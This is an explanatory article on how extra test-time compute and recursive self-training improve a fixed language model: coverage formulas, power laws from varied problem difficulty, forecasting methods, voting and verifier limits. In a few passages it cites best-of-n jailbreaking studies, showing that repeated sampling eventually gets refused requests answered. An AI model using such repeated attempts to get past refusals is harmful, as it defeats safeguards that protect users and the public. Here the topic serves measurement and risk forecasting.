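# Scaling laws for recursive self-training, and how far test-time compute can push a fixed model

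## What is being measured, and why do the two questions belong together?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies have mostly improved these models by building bigger ones and training them on more human writing. Two other methods need neither. A user can let a finished model use more computation on each problem, or a developer can train a model on its own output and repeat the cycle. Research of this kind has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) is a survey of papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Its main search found fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The questions for both methods are how much they improve results, whether a formula can predict the improvement, and where it stops.

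### The basic terms

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Text goes in and comes out as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because of this random drawing, called *sampling*, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

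A *fixed model* is one whose weights stay the same while people use or test it. Its answers can still improve with more *test-time compute* (also called inference compute), the computation used on a problem after training. This is usually measured in tokens, because the compute needed to generate text is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens written (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write on one task before the software stops it.

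There are two basic ways to use test-time compute. *Serial scaling* uses it for one longer attempt, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, finds mistakes and tries another approach. *Parallel scaling* uses it for several independent attempts. Many systems combine the two.

When a model makes several attempts at a problem, its score depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems, and on 70 problems at least one attempt is correct. Its *coverage*, often written pass@10, is 70%. To give one answer per problem, something must then pick a correct attempt without being told which attempts are correct. This step is called *selection*. Zhao and Ren illustrate the loss with a selector that picks correctly in 88% of the cases where a correct attempt exists. In the example, this selector would give about 62 correct answers, and the accuracy of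 the selected answers could never exceed 88%, however many attempts the model made.

Whatever judges an answer is a *verifier*: a test suite for a computer program, a proof checker, another model, or the model itself. Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for checkers that come with a guarantee, and call the rest judges. They have a reason to be strict. In the literature they surveyed, the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement came with the most reliable checkers, and the weakest came where a model assessed itself. (That is a pattern across papers that differ in many other ways, so it is suggestive rather than a measured effect.)

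*Self-training* changes a model's weights. In one *round*, the model generates answers, a verifier filters or scores them, and the developers train the model on the result. *Recursive* self-training starts each round from the model that the last round produced. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes the problems as well as the answers, and each round discards problems that duplicate earlier ones. A better model is supposed to help the next round by writing better problems, supplying more accurate training targets and judging its own data more reliably.

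### When a fitted curve is a scaling law

A *scaling law* has to predict results it was not fitted to. A close fit to past results is weak evidence, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers will pass close to almost any set of points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends holding out some of the budgets, or running a larger experiment after fitting the smaller ones, and judging the formula by how well it predicts those results.

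In particle physics, for example, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to models that had each used at most 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations in training. It then tested the formula on five larger models, the largest trained with more than a hundred times that amount. The formula predicted the *loss* of all five, a measure of prediction error that training reduces, to within 1%. Scaling laws have their best record when ordinary training is scaled up, as it was here, and that record does not automatically carry over to test-time compute or to rounds of self-training.

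Part of the difficulty is choosing the shape of the curve. Under a *power law*, each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Under an *exponential approach to a ceiling*, each added unit of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the gains run out much sooner. An *S-curve* rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The table gives invented accuracies for one curve of each kind, where *C* is compute.

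| Compute (*C*) | Power law: 100 − 80 × *C*^(−0.15) | Exponential approach: 46 − 32 × e^(−*C*/4) | S-curve: 60 / (1 + (2.5/*C*)^0.7) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 4 | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| 8 | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| 16 | 47% | 45% | 47% |
| 64 | 57% | 46% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 72% | 46% | 59% |

Up to 8 units, the columns agree to within one percentage point. Chance alone typically moves a score of 40% on a 1,000-question test by about a point and a half, so results up to 8 units would be consistent with any of the three formulas. At 1,024 units, the forecasts are up to 26 points apart. Each formula has adjustable numbers that can be set to fit a short stretch of data, but the formulas are based on different assumptions about how much improvement remains, and the early results provide little information about that.

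The power law has no ceiling below 100%, but further gains can require more compute than is practical. Zhao and Ren show that with an exponent of α, halving the error multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/α). For the exponent of 0.15 in the table, this is a factor of about 100.

The same ambiguity turns up in real data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of sampled answers that earned a reward. They fitted two shapes to the scores from two training runs of a 14-billion-weight model: an S-curve, and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which rises by the same number of points per doubling of compute and has no ceiling. Both shapes explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores on average, and they were often nearly indistinguishable. When both runs were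 continued to almost twice the compute, the one trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve had predicted, on several tests and on the average score. The quality of the early fits had not shown which run would flatten.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a longer run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a power law to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted that the pass rate on the validation set would eventually reach 100%. The actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. An S-curve fitted to the same points put the ceiling at 64.5%. When the researchers dropped the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling moved to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed the same. This is good evidence for the S-curve on that training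 recipe, but Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run shows that it does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

### What a flat accuracy curve leaves open

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so an accuracy curve that keeps rising must eventually flatten, even if the model's ability is still growing. On problems that need ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time scores about 90%. If it improves to 99.9% per step, a tenfold reduction in mistakes, its score rises only to 99%, which looks like a plateau on a chart. On problems with a hundred steps, the same improvement raises the score from 37% to 90%. Zhao and Ren also use this arithmetic to explain the opposite illusion, in which smooth progress on each step looks like a sudden jump on a long task.

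A plateau near 100% may mean only that the test has run out of hard questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about multiple-choice tests, which can saturate while the model's underlying loss is still falling. A plateau at 65% needs another explanation, such as faulty questions or problems the method cannot solve, and again the curve alone does not show which. Harder problems, or a measure without an upper limit, can help distinguish these cases.

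### Why the two questions meet

Extra compute lets a fixed model produce better answers than it usually gives. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem on one attempt in ten, and a test suite can recognise the correct program. With a few dozen attempts the user will nearly always get a working program, but has to repeat the search for each new problem. If the developers train the model on the programs that passed, it may come to solve such problems on, say, five attempts in ten, so users would need far fewer attempts.

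*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this amortisation, because the computation for the search is done in advance, during training, rather than for every question. The argument assumes that a model's scores for its own answers often track their quality, but that finding a high-scoring answer can take a great deal of computation. Where this holds, the model could produce better answers than it normally does. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish the two methods by whether anything in the system has changed after the answer is produced. Extra search typically changes nothing, but agreement among many attempts, or a verifier's verdict on them, can supply the signal for a lasting update.

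The search or the verifier is essential. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a model trained on an unfiltered sample of its own output can at best stay the same. The training loss is lowest when the new model's probabilities equal the old one's, so perfect imitation reproduces the original model. Any gain has to come from picking the better answers, searching longer than usual, or using outside information such as the result of running a program.

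This makes a fixed model's performance with extra test-time compute a rough guide to what the model could learn from one round of self-training. If fifty attempts and a verifier produce nothing better than a single attempt, the model has nothing new to learn from that round. Recursion also requires each new search to find something beyond what the model has already learned from earlier ones, and it is far from obvious that it will.

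AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest early case in which the cycle worked. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. A neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search used both to choose a move, usually a better one than the network would have chosen alone. After each game the program adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the result, and the updated network guided the search in later games. Within four hours of training it had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had described the same kind of cycle some months earlier in *Thinking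 Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, with a fast network learning from a slow search. Silver and colleagues also measured how the finished, fixed network gained strength with more thinking time per move, so their paper covered both of the present questions. It helped a great deal that the rules of chess score every finished game without error, which is possible for few questions put to a language model. It also helped that the search disagreed with the network often enough to be worth learning from. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute may largely repeat the network's first preference, so many positions add little new to learn.

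People designed AlphaZero's network, search and rule for updating the weights, and the program did not revise any of them. Recursive self-training of language models also changes the weights from round to round but not the procedure. An AI system that proposes new training methods, runs the experiments and redesigns the procedure is doing something else, although people often call both "recursive self-improvement". Chen and colleagues put the two in separate categories. They argue that the quality of the signal a model generates for itself limits the gain from self-training, whereas automated research can improve one system after another. Evidence about one may not apply to the other, because a self-training loop can stall while research into better recipes carries on, and an AI system that does research could speed up the field without any model training on its own output. Nearly all of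 the 1,250 papers in Chen and colleagues' survey concern the more modest kind of improvement, in which a system gets better by a fixed outside standard and people still check the results.

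## How fast do more attempts find a correct answer?

Extra attempts are useful only if at least one is correct, whether a user wants a single working answer or a developer wants good answers to train on. For one problem, basic probability gives the chance of finding a correct answer within any number of attempts. Progress on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems, also depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. When they vary widely, progress is far slower than the one-problem calculation suggests.

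### One problem

Let *p* be the chance that a model solves a particular problem on one attempt, so that its chance of failing is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The chance that all *k* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*k*, falls exponentially because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − *p*. With *p* = 25%, it is 75% after one attempt, 5.6% after ten and about one in three trillion after 100. On harder problems, where *p* is small, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* attempts, or 300 at *p* = 1% and 30,000 at *p* = 0.01%.

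Independence is a reasonable assumption when every attempt starts from scratch with the same prompt and settings. The formula does not apply when the prompt for a new attempt includes earlier failures or a test suite's error messages, because *p* then changes from one attempt to the next.

Experimenters do not know *p*, so they estimate coverage by counting. They generate some number of attempts, mark each one right or wrong, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* of them would include at least one correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, for example, 17 of the 45 possible pairs include a correct attempt, so the estimated coverage at two attempts is 38%. This method only works for *k* up to the number of attempts made, so coverage beyond that has to be forecast.

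### A whole benchmark

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematical word problems, and MiniF2F-MATH contains formal mathematics that the proof checker Lean can verify. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains reported bugs in real software for a model to fix. On the first four, two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at every problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a long exchange between the model and software tools, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each bug.

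Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Some weaker models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000 on CodeContests. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the shape of the curves still needs explaining.

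If every issue in SWE-bench Lite had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, the share left unsolved after 250 attempts would have been 0.841^250, or roughly 10^(−19). The actual share was 44%. On other tasks too, coverage often rose by similar amounts for each tenfold increase in attempts, instead of quickly reaching 100%.

Brown and colleagues fitted these curves with the formula *c* = exp(*a* × *k*^*b*), where *c* is coverage and *a* and *b* are negative numbers chosen separately for each model and task. Taking the logarithm gives −log *c* = −*a* × *k*^*b*, which is a power law in the number of attempts. When coverage is near 100%, −log *c* is almost equal to the share of problems missed, so under the formula that share also approximately follows a power law. The two quantities differ a lot at low coverage; at 10% coverage, the share missed is 0.9 but −log *c* is 2.3. The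 formula matched most of the curves closely, but the fit was visibly worse on MiniF2F-MATH. The researchers called it less exact than the scaling laws for training.

On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Averaged over the whole benchmark, it falls much more slowly, as a power law, which seems contradictory.

### How differences in difficulty produce a power law

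The contradiction disappears if the problems have different success rates. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems. After that, nearly all the misses come from hard problems, where each new attempt reduces the chance of failure by only a tiny fraction. The benchmark's miss rate is an average of many exponential curves, one for each problem, and the slowest-falling curves make up most of it as attempts increase.

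The *Beta distribution*, a family of distributions for a number between 0 and 1, makes this precise. Its shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Its density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, lowering it further puts more problems close to a success rate of zero.

To find the share of problems missed after *k* attempts, average (1 − *p*)^*k* over the distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)^*k* only raises the exponent of (1 − *p*) from β − 1 to β + *k* − 1, so the integral has a known form:

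share missed = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *k*) / Γ(α + β + *k*)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Only the right-hand bracket depends on *k*, and for large *k* it is very close to *k*^(−α). The share missed therefore falls roughly as *k*^(−α), a power law whose exponent comes from the distribution of difficulty.

If α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the mean success rate is 25% and the left-hand bracket is about 1.13. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has a 25% success rate.

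| Attempts | Missed, if every problem has *p* = 25% | Missed, if success rates follow Beta(0.5, 1.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 34% |
| 100 | about 1 in 3 trillion | 11% |
| 1,000 | effectively none | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | effectively none | 1.1% |

The average score on a single attempt is the same for both benchmarks, so it can't be used to predict which curve each will follow. On the mixed benchmark, halving the miss rate takes 4 times as many attempts (2^(1/0.5)), and cutting it from 11% to 1.1% takes 100 times as many.

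As a rule of thumb, the problems still unsolved after *k* attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/*k*. In this example, about 13% of the problems have a rate below 1%, close to the 11% missed after 100 attempts. About 1.3% have a rate below 0.01%, close to the 1.1% missed after 10,000 attempts.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same power law. They also prove that, for a given mean success rate, any variation in difficulty between problems lowers coverage after two or more attempts. Calculating coverage from a benchmark's average score therefore overestimates it, sometimes hugely, as on SWE-bench Lite.

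The power law does not require a Beta distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the exponent depends only on how the density of success rates *p* behaves near zero. If the density there is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), −log *c* falls as *k*^(−*b*). The paper also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in coverage implies this pattern among the hardest problems. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *b* is 1, and halving the misses takes about twice as many attempts. If every problem has a success rate above some fixed positive minimum, the misses eventually fall exponentially and there is no power law.

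Their data fit this account. They used results that Brown's group had collected from Pythia, a family of small research models, on 128 MATH problems. They also used results from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who had repeatedly tried to *jailbreak* several commercial models, or get them to answer harmful requests they are trained to refuse. On individual problems and prompts, the misses fell exponentially, and where the average followed a power law, the success rates were concentrated near zero as required. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the one exception in the jailbreaking data, with an average that fell faster than any power law. The attacks had succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average down.

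The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. A new set of problems with a different mix of difficulty can give the same model a different curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the mix needed for a power law turns up so often. Benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pay attention to a neat power law than to an irregular curve. Both reasons are conjectures, and neither gives much reason to expect the same exponent on users' own problems.

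A real benchmark also has a finite number of problems, so the power law cannot continue forever. Eventually only the hardest solvable problem remains unsolved, and the chance of missing it falls exponentially with more attempts. With 128 problems drawn from the Beta distribution in the table, the lowest success rate would typically be around 0.004%, so the power law would break down somewhere in the tens of thousands of attempts. Well before that, the percentages depend on very few problems, since a miss rate of 1.1% on 128 problems is one or two problems.

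### Forecasting coverage from a small sample

Making 10,000 attempts at every problem takes too much compute for most purposes, so the practical task is to forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts from perhaps 50 attempts per problem. A common method is to calculate coverage at each number of attempts from 1 to 50, plot the points on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this works badly. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not separate pieces of evidence, and some are much noisier than others, although ordinary line-fitting treats them alike. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. In their tests, the straight line often went above 100%, which is impossible. (The version they describe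 fits a power law to coverage itself. The exponential formula from *Large Language Monkeys* cannot exceed 100% when *a* is negative, so that particular failure comes from the choice of formula.)

An alternative is to estimate the distribution of success rates and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting problems into bands according to their measured success rates. On simulated data, where they knew the true exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line method. Kazdan and colleagues found that this version consistently forecast too little coverage at large numbers of attempts, because the way it grouped low rates made the hard problems look more numerous than they were. (Schaeffer and Kazdan worked on both papers, so they were partly correcting their own method.)

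The newer method fits the Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts. It chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, assuming each problem's success rate comes from that distribution. A problem with no successes in 50 attempts then counts as evidence of a low success rate, not as proof that the rate is zero, since a problem with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time. Finally, the method puts the fitted α and β into the formula for the share missed.

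The method also changes how attempts are allocated, giving each new one to the problem with the fewest successes so far. Ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Easy problems quickly record a success and then get no more attempts until the hard ones have recorded one too. Kazdan and colleagues support this choice with a theoretical result for a simpler estimator. To forecast coverage at *k* attempts, the ideal number of attempts on a problem with success rate *p* is proportional to the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*)^(2*k*−1), which is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*). For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, the most informative problems are therefore those with a success rate near 0.05%, while a problem with a 25% rate adds almost no information.

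The test used stored results for about 100 to 200 problems each from MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used for jailbreaking. Each problem had 10,000 recorded attempts. The forecasts used only a small part of these, and the true curve came from the full record. In one comparison, the total budget was 10,000 attempts, an average of 50 to 100 per problem. The new forecasts were the closest to the true curve across the models and datasets, and on MATH they had the lowest mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and measured coverage) for nearly every budget and number of attempts. These results show how the methods rank, but they don't give a margin of error for a forecast on another benchmark.

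The researchers could not isolate how much of the improvement in the real data came from directing attempts at hard problems. In simulations, this strategy helped greatly when a benchmark had many easy problems and a few very hard ones. In every other case they tried, it did about as well as dividing attempts equally, or better.

### What limits coverage

Some problems stay unsolved no matter how many attempts the model makes. Bay and Yearick show that coverage approaches 100% minus the share of problems with a success rate of zero. If a model can never solve 5% of a benchmark, its coverage can't exceed 95%.

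A success rate of exactly zero is rarer than it sounds. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce every correct answer, but this can take more attempts than anyone could ever run. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, so their coverage there was effectively zero. A model can also score zero on a problem because the answer key is wrong, as happened with the only GSM8K problem on which the larger Llama 3 model never matched the key in 10,000 attempts.

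No practical number of attempts can distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. A problem with a success rate of 0.01% has a 37% chance of producing 10,000 failures in a row. After such a run, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.03%. At 0.03%, a million attempts would almost certainly solve the problem, while at zero they never would.

The Beta method assumes that no share of the problems has a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% coverage. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's problems are impossible and the rest follow the Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution from the table. A Beta distribution with α ≈ 0.41 and β ≈ 1.30 matches the benchmark's coverage at 1 and 100 attempts and stays within 1.5 percentage points of it in between. On a benchmark of 150 problems, chance could easily account for a gap of that size. At 10,000 attempts,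 though, the fitted distribution would leave 2.4% of the problems unsolved, while the true figure would be 6.1%, and more attempts would never bring it below 5%.

Coverage can also overstate a model's ability, because it includes problems the model solved by luck. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right one time in a thousand. A thousand guesses would find the answer 63% of the time, and 10,000 would almost always find it. High coverage on such questions is weak evidence that the model can do the mathematics.

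Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading 105 solutions that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found over 90% of them sound. That is reassuring for GSM8K, but only 15 of the solutions came from problems that the model solved on at most 10% of attempts, where lucky guesses are most likely to matter. The result for the tiny model Pythia-160M on MATH is more doubtful. Its coverage rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts, but a short final answer is enough to pass a MATH problem. The same model solved nothing on CodeContests, where a guess would have to be a working program. The researchers attribute that failure to a lack of code in Pythia's training data, which may well be right, but lucky guesses could still have raised its coverage on MATH.

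Faulty tests add further noise. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that could give different verdicts on the same solution, so each extra attempt was another chance to pass by accident. The results were similar without those problems. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python reference solutions were too strict and rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

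### How far to trust a forecast

Kazdan and colleagues mostly tested forecasts for 10 to 1,000 attempts, made from an average of about 1 to 100 attempts per problem. They could not check success rates below 0.01%, because they had only 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They say AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts, because their models serve enormous numbers of users. A jailbreak that works once in a million attempts would be too rare to measure in these data, but would still be likely to succeed somewhere in a large service.

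On this evidence, it is reasonable to forecast coverage at about ten times the number of attempts made per problem if the benchmark resembles those used in the tests. At a hundred times, the forecast depends heavily on whether the hardest problems follow the assumed distribution, and beyond that it is mostly assumption. A developer can easily check part of this by fitting the forecast to the earlier attempts and comparing it with the later ones. Each forecast applies only to one model with fixed settings, because further training changes the success rates. Reinforcement learning in particular can affect coverage at one attempt differently from coverage at a thousand.

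Checking a forecast requires an accurately measured curve, which also takes many generated answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied how many are needed when a verifier picks one answer from the attempts, a step that is itself a large source of error. On 100 questions, 6,400 answers are enough to estimate the whole curve from 1 to 64 attempts. A standard design needs 192,000 to guarantee with 95% confidence that every point is within about three percentage points of the true value. Their own procedure avoids the uncertainty of drawing questions at random by returning to every question in each round, and it needed 79,133 answers on a new set of questions. A formula they had fitted beforehand predicted that number to within 0.6%, but it did not forecast accuracy or coverage. The same procedure can certify coverage curves.

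## How much of the gain survives when one answer must be chosen?

High coverage helps a user who needs one answer only if the selection method picks a correct one. Three methods are common. *Majority voting* returns the most frequent answer. *Best-of-n* generates *n* attempts, scores each with a *reward model* (a model trained to predict how good an answer is) and returns the highest-scoring attempt. *Resampling* generates attempts one at a time until a verifier accepts one.

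In majority voting, the winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not necessarily more than half. Voting works only when answers can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a simple vote cannot choose between programs.

### What a vote converges on

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and many different answers the rest of the time. Choosing the most common answer in a large sample will then almost always give that wrong answer, because each answer's share of the sample will be close to its probability.

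Bay and Yearick use the law of large numbers to prove the general result that, as the number of draws grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. They call this limit the *modal ceiling*, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

Voting helps when the wrong answers are spread across several alternatives. If each draw has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of seven wrong ones, the most common answer in 100 draws is right more than 99% of the time.

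Most benchmarks contain both kinds of problem. The table shows an invented benchmark where, on half the problems, the right answer gets 30% of the draws and loses to a wrong answer with 45%, as above. On the other half, the right answer gets 80%.

| Draws | Vote correct, 30% problems | Vote correct, 80% problems | Vote correct, whole benchmark | Coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 55% | 55% |
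| 9 | 30% | 98% | 64% | 98% |
| 25 | 19% | over 99% | 60% | over 99% |
| 100 | 4% | over 99% | 52% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | over 99% | 50% | over 99% |

As the number of draws grows, voting accuracy first rises because the easier problems improve quickly, then falls as the wrong answer wins more of the votes on the harder ones. With 100 draws, voting is less accurate than a single draw, even though almost every problem has a right answer among its attempts. Bay and Yearick use this mix of easier and harder problems to explain why voting accuracy did not rise steadily with more calls to the model in earlier experiments.

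They also measured the gap between coverage and voting in two sets of attempts that other researchers had released. One, from Brown's group, had 10,000 attempts per problem on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B's coverage was essentially 100%, while its voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. Llama 3 70B's voting accuracy reached 97%.

The gap was far larger in the other set, where the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. About 27% of single attempts were correct, the vote reached 45%, and coverage reached 88%. Voting clearly helped, but on 43% of the problems the model had produced a right answer that the vote did not return. The right answer made up more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came on problems the model usually got wrong, where the right answer could still win because the wrong answers were scattered.

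Bay and Yearick claim that a vote settles within a few dozen attempts and that any more are wasted. In the MATH data, voting accuracy hardly moved after about 64 attempts. They relate the settling point to an *effective number of answers*, 1/Σ*p*², where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of all the different answers. A model that spreads its attempts evenly over ten answers has an effective number of ten. The median in the MATH data was about 13, so 256 attempts mostly repeated a small set of answers.

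This is plausible as a claim about benchmark averages, but the direct evidence comes from one small model at one setting, and Brown and colleagues put the plateau later, at several hundred samples. Individual problems can also need many more samples. If the two leading answers come up in 42% and 40% of draws, it takes roughly 8,000 draws before the more common one wins nearly every vote, though problems this close would have to be common to move the average much. Bay and Yearick suggest that more varied sampling, from different prompts or a mixture of models, could raise the plateau itself. They specified an experiment to test part of this but did not run it.

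### A separate limit on measurement

Bay and Yearick describe a *correlation ceiling* too, and it is easy to confuse with the limit on voting. It concerns how precisely a set of attempts measures a model's average accuracy. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, simply because some problems are easier than others. If ρ is the correlation between their results, then *n* attempts per problem carry as much information about average accuracy as

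*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results would. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so even 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth only about two independent results per problem. A developer who wants a better estimate should add problems instead of attempts. (This applies when the benchmark stands for a wider range of problems. If the developer only cares about the problems on the list, more attempts do keep improving the estimate.)

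The formula has no bearing on which answer wins a vote. Even when draws on a problem are completely independent, a wrong answer wins if it is the most common one.

### Picking the highest score

A reward model can pick an answer that came up only once, so best-of-n is not limited to the most common answer. With perfect scores, it would match coverage. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tested how close real scores come, drawing 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on MATH500, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and two versions of the general-knowledge test MMLU.

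| How the answer was chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Highest score from one leading reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Coverage (any of 100 correct) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The top reward model closed about 18% of the gap between single-answer accuracy and coverage, barely more than voting did. Averaging ten reward models did worse than using the top one alone, and on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond it did worse than taking the first answer.

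More attempts would probably not have helped these scores much. Sarkar and Baichoo calculated best-of-n curves for 185 combinations of stored answers and scores from the same research group. The median curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth attempt, and 174 of the 185 had done so by the 64th.

The curve can also turn downwards, because choosing the highest score favours both right answers and scoring errors. Suppose 20% of a model's draws are right and the reward model usually ranks them above the wrong ones. The exception is one draw in 1,000, a wrong answer that outscores every right answer because of some feature such as length, which reward models can learn to favour. Best-of-n then returns a right answer only if the sample contains at least one right answer and none of these overrated wrong ones. That happens 88% of the time with 10 draws and 97%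 with 30. It falls to 90% with 100 draws, 37% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000, because larger samples are more likely to include an overrated wrong answer.

This is *over-optimisation* of a learned score. The numbers here are invented, and where a real curve turns depends on how often such flukes occur and how highly they score. Sarkar and Baichoo's curves provide little evidence about very large samples because they came from only 100 stored answers per question. A fluke that occurs once in 10,000 draws would be missing from nearly all of those sets, so a flat curve up to 64 attempts does not show that the same score would be safe at 10,000.

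### Resampling until a verifier accepts

A verifier that accepts or rejects each answer separately allows a simpler calculation. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers to a problem that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all draws, a share *p* × *t* is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*) × *f* is wrong and accepted. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

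odds after acceptance = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*t* / *f*).

The first factor is the odds that an answer is right before the check, so acceptance multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones multiplies them by 20. At *p* = 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, so an accepted answer is right about 51% of the time. The next table gives the chance that an accepted answer is right, with *t* = 1 throughout.

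| Right answers among draws (*p*) | *f* = 25% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 80% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 98% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 91% |

The formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but an accepted answer has the same chance of being right whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth. At *p* = 1% and *f* = 5%, the verifier accepts an answer after about 17 attempts on average, and that answer is wrong five times out of six.

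If a verifier rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the user needs about twice as many attempts and always ends up with a right answer. But if it accepts a wrong answer, the search ends, so further sampling cannot correct the mistake.

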